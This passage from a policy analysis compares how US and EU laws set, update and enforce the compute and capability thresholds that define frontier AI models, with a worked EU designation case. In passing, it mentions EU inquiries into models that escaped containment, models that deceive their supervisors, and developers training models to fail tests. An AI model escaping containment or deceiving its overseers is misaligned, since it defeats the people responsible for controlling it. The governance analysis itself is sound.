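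The Act would sort developers into tiers. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports the sponsors' summary, in which a developer's duties depend on its size and include risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) describes obligations that depend on what a system can do and are lightest for companies that only use other firms' AI tools. These descriptions are compatible if size determines which companies are covered and capability determines how much they must do.

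The power to make rules, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers very strong, is the important part for keeping the law current. A regulator with this power could respond to a disclosure like Anthropic's without waiting for Congress. It would also have better information than a Californian department writing a yearly report, because the verification organisations would be inside the companies, testing their models.

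Fathom (2026) makes a related argument, that rules fixed in a statute can't keep up with the technology. Fathom is a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed private verifiers and has an obvious stake in it. The Act would instead set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leave the methods to competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke. This keeps the tests current but does less to keep coverage current, since a verifier examines only companies that some rule already covers.

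The June draft would have displaced state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized". California's yearly review would then have little to update. In three years the compute needed for a given capability could fall to about a twenty-seventh of its current level, and if the federal regulator did nothing in that time, no state could act in its place. The present arrangement is slow, but it lets any of the three state legislatures act without the others.

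The bill is unlikely to pass soon. In mid-September it was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined vote in December. After the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Wiblin reported that overriding state AI laws was no longer a realistic prospect for the rest of the old Congress. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. It would then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin also points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the president opposes binding rules and could veto the bill, and that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

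### Open models and a regulator's discretion

A regulator that can lower a threshold can also extend the law to people Congress did not have in mind, and developers of open models have the most reason to worry. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but a developer can do neither once it has published the weights, so a duty to contain incidents could amount to a ban on publishing. Sacks's warning that a law will "eventually" reach far beyond the frontier is a stronger objection when an official can make the change without an Act of Congress.

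The sponsors answer that the bill concentrates on the largest developers. That describes the bill as introduced, but it only partly addresses the fear of what a regulator might do later. A better reply is that Congress can limit the regulator's power when granting it. A statute can let the regulator change the compute threshold but fix the size condition, so that no regulation could bring in a university or a small open-source group. It can also require published evidence and a comment period for each change, and a delay before a lower threshold applies to models already released.

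Courts would enforce such limits more strictly than they once did. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A regulator could not expect courts to defer to a stretched reading of "frontier developer". But if Congress clearly authorised the regulator to set a number within certain bounds, courts would still respect the number it chose, so how well the limits constrain the regulator depends on how tightly Congress draws those bounds.

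Exempting all open models would go too far the other way. An open model with dangerous abilities is at least as worrying as a closed one, because nobody can recall it once it is released. A size condition would already exempt most open-source developers without letting a company like Meta avoid the law by publishing its weights.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Speed | Who is accountable for the number | Durability | Where companies can apply pressure |
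|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive default that an agency may replace | Immediate start; the replacement was unfinished after 15 months | The president and the Commerce Secretary | Ends when a president revokes it | The White House and the department |
| Agency power to reset the figure (SB 1047) | Yearly, after public comment and a board's approval | The agency and the board | Needs a statute to remove; the old number stays if the agency does nothing | The comment process and board appointments |
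| Yearly advice to the legislature (SB 53) | A year or more after the advice on the ordinary route | Elected legislators | Very high, even for a number that is wrong | Every committee and vote |
| Federal regulator with broad rulemaking power (FRONTIER Act) | Often a year or more for each rule | The regulator, under Congress and the courts | The power would last, but a new administration could reverse the rules | The regulator, its budget and its appointed head |

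Agencies should in principle be able to update thresholds faster than legislatures, but they have not yet shown this in practice. Commerce took more than ten months just to propose a rule that left the main threshold unchanged, while New York's legislature replaced a whole definition in about three, though with the governor's support from the start. An agency can also keep making small corrections after politicians have moved on to other issues, but no American agency has had the chance to try this.

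Accountability to voters is a reason for legislators to decide whether a law should cover the most advanced models or any model above a fixed level of danger. That is a political question, and a technical office shouldn't settle it by adjusting a threshold. Once a statute has settled it, the argument for a vote on each new threshold is much weaker, because few voters will hold a legislator responsible for the difference between 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations.

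These measures are harder to rank on durability, because a durable rule keeps a bad threshold in place as well as a good one. The executive order was too easy to revoke for companies to base long-term plans on it. SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its threshold, a stopgap from 2023, will remain in force until a majority agrees on a replacement. SB 1047's fallback clause was a sensible compromise, since it kept the duties in force without making the old threshold permanent.

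Pressure on legislatures is clearly documented. Opposition to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to update its definition and helped to raise its revenue threshold fivefold. Agencies would face pressure too, because few people understand these thresholds well, and they move between governments, research groups and companies. Thirteen people wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53, of whom one now works for Anthropic and another for California's Office of Emergency Services. But an agency has to publish its reasons and answer comments on the record, so outsiders can see which arguments changed the threshold. Legislators can amend a bill without evidence that the change will improve it. The Assembly's analysis records that they removed the updating power from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, but they didn't have to show that the definition would work better without it.

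## Finding and designating models that the threshold misses

Even a well-maintained threshold misclassifies some models, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do. A law can correct these errors by letting an authority bring individual models into scope or exempt them. This power works for any training method and, unlike an anti-avoidance clause, doesn't require proof of the developer's motive. But the authority has to know that the model exists, and each decision takes staff and evidence. The AI Act allows both kinds of correction, while the laws of California, New York and Illinois allow neither.

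### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Providers file through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

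It can be hard to tell when a provider "knows" that a model will cross the threshold. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compare six possible moments, from the planning of the data centre, up to a year before training, to the end of the training run. They recommend the moment when the provider commits its chips to pre-training, usually between a few days and two weeks before the start. By then, small experiments have produced a reliable estimate, and the provider hasn't yet spent most of the compute. This moment may disappear if developers start training their models continuously. Erben and colleagues suggest that notification could then depend on when the provider commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time.

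Article 52, read literally, also requires developers to report a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But until a delegated act sets benchmarks, the European Commission's guidelines require this only for models that meet the compute threshold and for very large modifications of systemic-risk models. On the Commission's reading, then, a developer that discovers its low-compute model is as capable as the best ones doesn't have to report it.

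A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model isn't among the most advanced, but its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. If the Commission accepts the argument, the risk duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

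Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The duties continue while a company waits, so a slow reply is expensive for a small company with an unremarkable model.

### How the Commission adds a model

The Commission can designate a model if the provider should have notified the Commission about it and didn't, in which case the provider may also face a fine. It can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII, even if the provider has done nothing wrong. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom it appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). *Recital 113* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), which explains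 these powers, describes alerts as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring.

The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Article 52(4) mentions only alerts on the first ground. This hardly limits the Commission, which can always act on its own initiative, but a careful panel would rely on both grounds. Under *Article 90*, the alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons.

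The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to issue an alert, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a provider only if a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports the request and the member shows that the task would fail without the documents. The AI Office can still refuse. Panel members may therefore have to build much of the case for an alert from public tests and their own experiments.

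Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, ask the provider for corrective measures or close the alert. The regulation doesn't list designation among these responses, so the two-week limit applies only to the start of an investigation. The Commission has no deadline for deciding whether the model belongs in the category.

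The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work and mentions no designation, alert or successful rebuttal. Other websites claim that the Commission designated models in May 2026, but those claims remain unconfirmed. They can be checked against the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, subject to confidentiality.

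### A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and starts selling it in the EU in February 2027. The model is ordinary at most tasks, but it finds and exploits software flaws as well as the best models. The company doesn't have to notify the Commission, because the model's training compute is 40 per cent below the threshold.

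A university group tests the model and publishes the results. The panel votes for an alert, and the AI Office receives it on 1 March. By 15 March the AI Office decides to request the company's compute records and test results, and gives the company four weeks to reply. It then spends six weeks testing the model. The company could object that Article 92 allows evaluations of systemic risk only for models already classified as having systemic risk. The AI Office can answer that the same article allows an evaluation when a provider's information is insufficient to check compliance. The AI Office could also buy access to the model as a customer.

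The Commission then applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion | Invented model | Does it support designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 50 billion | No |
| Quality or size of the training data | 20 trillion tokens | Slightly |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Slightly, since it is fairly close to the threshold |
| Types of input and output | Text and code | No |
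| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Exploits software flaws as well as the best models, with little human help | Strongly |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | 1,200 business users | No |
| Number of registered end users | 40,000 | No |

Annex XIII requires the Commission to take these criteria into account but gives them no weights, and a model doesn't have to meet all of them. The company would reply that its model is good at one thing, while the most advanced models are good at nearly everything. The Commission could answer that the AI Act expressly treats offensive cyber capabilities as a source of systemic risk, a point Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* makes about Claude Mythos. Designation seems justified because the company's model could do as much damage in that field as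 a model several times its size. But the Commission would have a stronger case if it first amended Annex XIII by delegated act, as Article 52(4) allows, to specify that top-level ability in one dangerous field can be enough for designation.

The case would be harder if the model could only attack software. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, even if their compute is well above 10^23 FLOP. A specialised hacking model might therefore not count as a general-purpose model, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

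If the Commission allows five weeks for a draft decision and the company's reply, it could designate the model around 1 July, four months after the alert. The company would then owe the full risk duties, but could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. During those four months, customers could use the model while the company owed none of these duties. If the company had published the weights, the Commission couldn't recall the copies by designating the model.

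### How a model leaves the category

The company can request a reassessment from six months after the designation, or about 1 January 2028. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that arose after the decision. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

The best new reason for lifting the designation would probably be that other models had improved. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission doesn't treat them as a fixed level. By 2028 the hypothetical model might be well behind the most advanced models but still as useful to a criminal, unless people had fixed the flaws it can find. The Commission could still rely on the model's impact, which Article 51 treats as an alternative to capabilities.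 If it relied on capabilities alone, it might have to lift the designation even though the model was no less dangerous.

Models that entered the category because of their compute can have the opposite problem of staying in it too long. In 2026, a provider might notify the Commission of a frontier model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP that is unremarkable by 2028. Article 52(2) lets the provider present counterarguments with its notification, but the right to request reassessment in Article 52(5) covers only models designated under Annex XIII. The Commission could choose to consider a later argument, but Article 52 does not require it to. The provider of a designated model below the threshold therefore has a clearer way to have it removed from the category than the provider of an outdated model above the threshold. Extending Article 52(5) to every model in the category would fix this and reduce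 the pressure to raise the threshold.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 relies on classified tests of cyber capability instead of a compute threshold. Under the order, the director of the NSA consults other officials and determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model under development reaches that level.

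If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order also directs officials to make covered models available, where appropriate, to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Coverage is therefore partly a way to give defenders early access.

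The order could cover the invented model despite its low compute. The NSA could recognise the model's abilities before release, months earlier than the Commission could. It could also replace its tests without a public procedure when they stopped distinguishing between models, and keeping them secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail them. But the arrangement is voluntary, so all of this depends on the developer choosing to take part.

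The order contains no published criteria, no deadline for a decision and no procedure for reassessment. It directs officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that few people would object to the cyber defence measures on their own, but argues that the order deserves more criticism than it has received.

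These gaps matter less while participation is truly voluntary, because a developer who disagrees with the NSA can release the model anyway. They would matter much more if officials used the same classified result to delay releases or award contracts, since a developer could not show that the test was wrong. A legislature that made the order binding could keep the test questions secret but publish the abilities they measure. It could also give developers the reasons for a decision and let a judge with security clearance review it.

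The focus on cyber capability is a separate weakness. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its supervisors, would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. Strong general models often have several dangerous abilities, so the cyber test will catch some of these models. It is least reliable for specialised models and for models whose developers deliberately remove hacking skills.

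### Checking declared totals and finding undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues note that a provider might break the European rules by understating the compute of a model it declares, or by not declaring the training run at all. The AI Office can check a declared total by comparing documents, but to find an undeclared run it must first learn who had enough chips. The invented model's developer has broken the rules in neither way, since it correctly calculated a total below the threshold. An authority therefore needs information about capabilities as well as compute to find its model.

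To check a developer's declared compute total, the AI Office can request one estimate based on chip records and another based on the model's size and data, and compare both with the energy used. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible under existing powers. They treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If a developer used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 6 × 10^24, the comparison probably wouldn't reveal the underreporting. A developer could also falsify all the documents so that they agree.

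Records from cloud companies are harder for a developer to falsify than its own figures. They show how many chips a customer rented, how long it used them and how fast the connections between them were, which gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud company, and a customer can split a run between several suppliers. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm their figures.

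To find undeclared runs, governments could require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, or keep a map of large computing clusters. Public announcements already reveal some clusters, and satellite images or electricity use could reveal others. These methods work best for very large runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 chips rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second could train the invented model in about three months. The Biden order's reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, corresponds to about 101,000 such chips. A map with that cut-off would miss the 2,000-chip cluster, which is about a fiftieth of that size.

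Benchmark results are more useful for small models. Erben and colleagues propose using a model's performance to estimate the compute normally needed to achieve it. An unexpectedly good score might mean that the developer lied about compute or that it trained the model efficiently. When deciding whether to designate a model, the AI Office doesn't have to establish which happened, because unusual capability is a reason to examine the model either way.

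| Source of information | What it can reveal | Can authorities use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own estimates | Large errors in a declared total | Yes |
| Cloud companies' records | Understated totals and some undeclared runs | Mostly with voluntary cooperation |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who could have carried out an undeclared run | Only where the law requires them |
| Maps of computing clusters | Sites of very large undeclared runs | Partly, from public information |
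| Outside compute estimates and benchmark tests | Surprising models, whether declared or not | Yes, but the compute estimates are rough |
| Serious-incident reports | Dangerous behaviour | Yes, but providers owe them only for models already covered |
| Whistleblowers | False totals, hidden runs and concealed test results | Yes, if employees come forward |
| Information requests | Documents held by a known provider | Yes |
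| Monitoring built into chips | Both kinds of breach, with high confidence | No, the technology isn't ready |

If the invented model broke into a hospital's network, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving systemic-risk models wouldn't yet apply to its provider. The AI Office would have to learn of the break-in from the hospital, the press or another authority. People can also report suspected violations confidentially through a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

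The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, including requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, using questions the panel helped write. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing; the legal position is clearer for models on sale.

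The AI Office could use the same power to look for models below the threshold. Most providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. Each year, the AI Office could ask all known providers for their compute totals and their best results on a few cyber and biology tests, which would take little work compared with evaluating every model. The requests would have to fit the powers in Article 91, which concern compliance, so the AI Office might have to make reporting the test results voluntary. Providers of free and open-source models below the threshold don't have to supply the same documentation, but anyone can download those models and test them.

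### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit reportedly had 36 people in July 2026. If an evaluation took five people six weeks, the unit could complete about 60 a year if it did nothing else, but it also has to answer rebuttals, read risk reports and support enforcement. The number of models is very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

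The panel adds expertise but not much working time. At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, members were still defining their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects. Under its rules, the European Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but that work, including any search for low-compute models, is unpaid apart from any travel expenses.

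Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, feared that national quotas would keep the best specialists off the panel. The rules call for at least one expert from each EU and European Economic Area country if a suitable candidate applies, which can take up 30 of the 60 seats. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, wanted more people who had tested frontier models outside the companies. But many of these testers work under contract to the developers, and the rules exclude anyone whose contract with a provider could affect their independence. This protects the panel's credibility but makes these testers harder to recruit.

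The AI Office has also invited outside experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models (European Commission's *Call for participants*), which suggests that it is still working out how to do some of this testing. With its reported staff, it can probably investigate a few suspicious models a year if somebody reports them, but it is unlikely to be able to search systematically among hundreds of smaller ones. Paying panel members for preliminary work on alerts and funding universities to test new models as they appear would help more than adding a few officials to read notifications, because providers of low-compute models don't send notifications.
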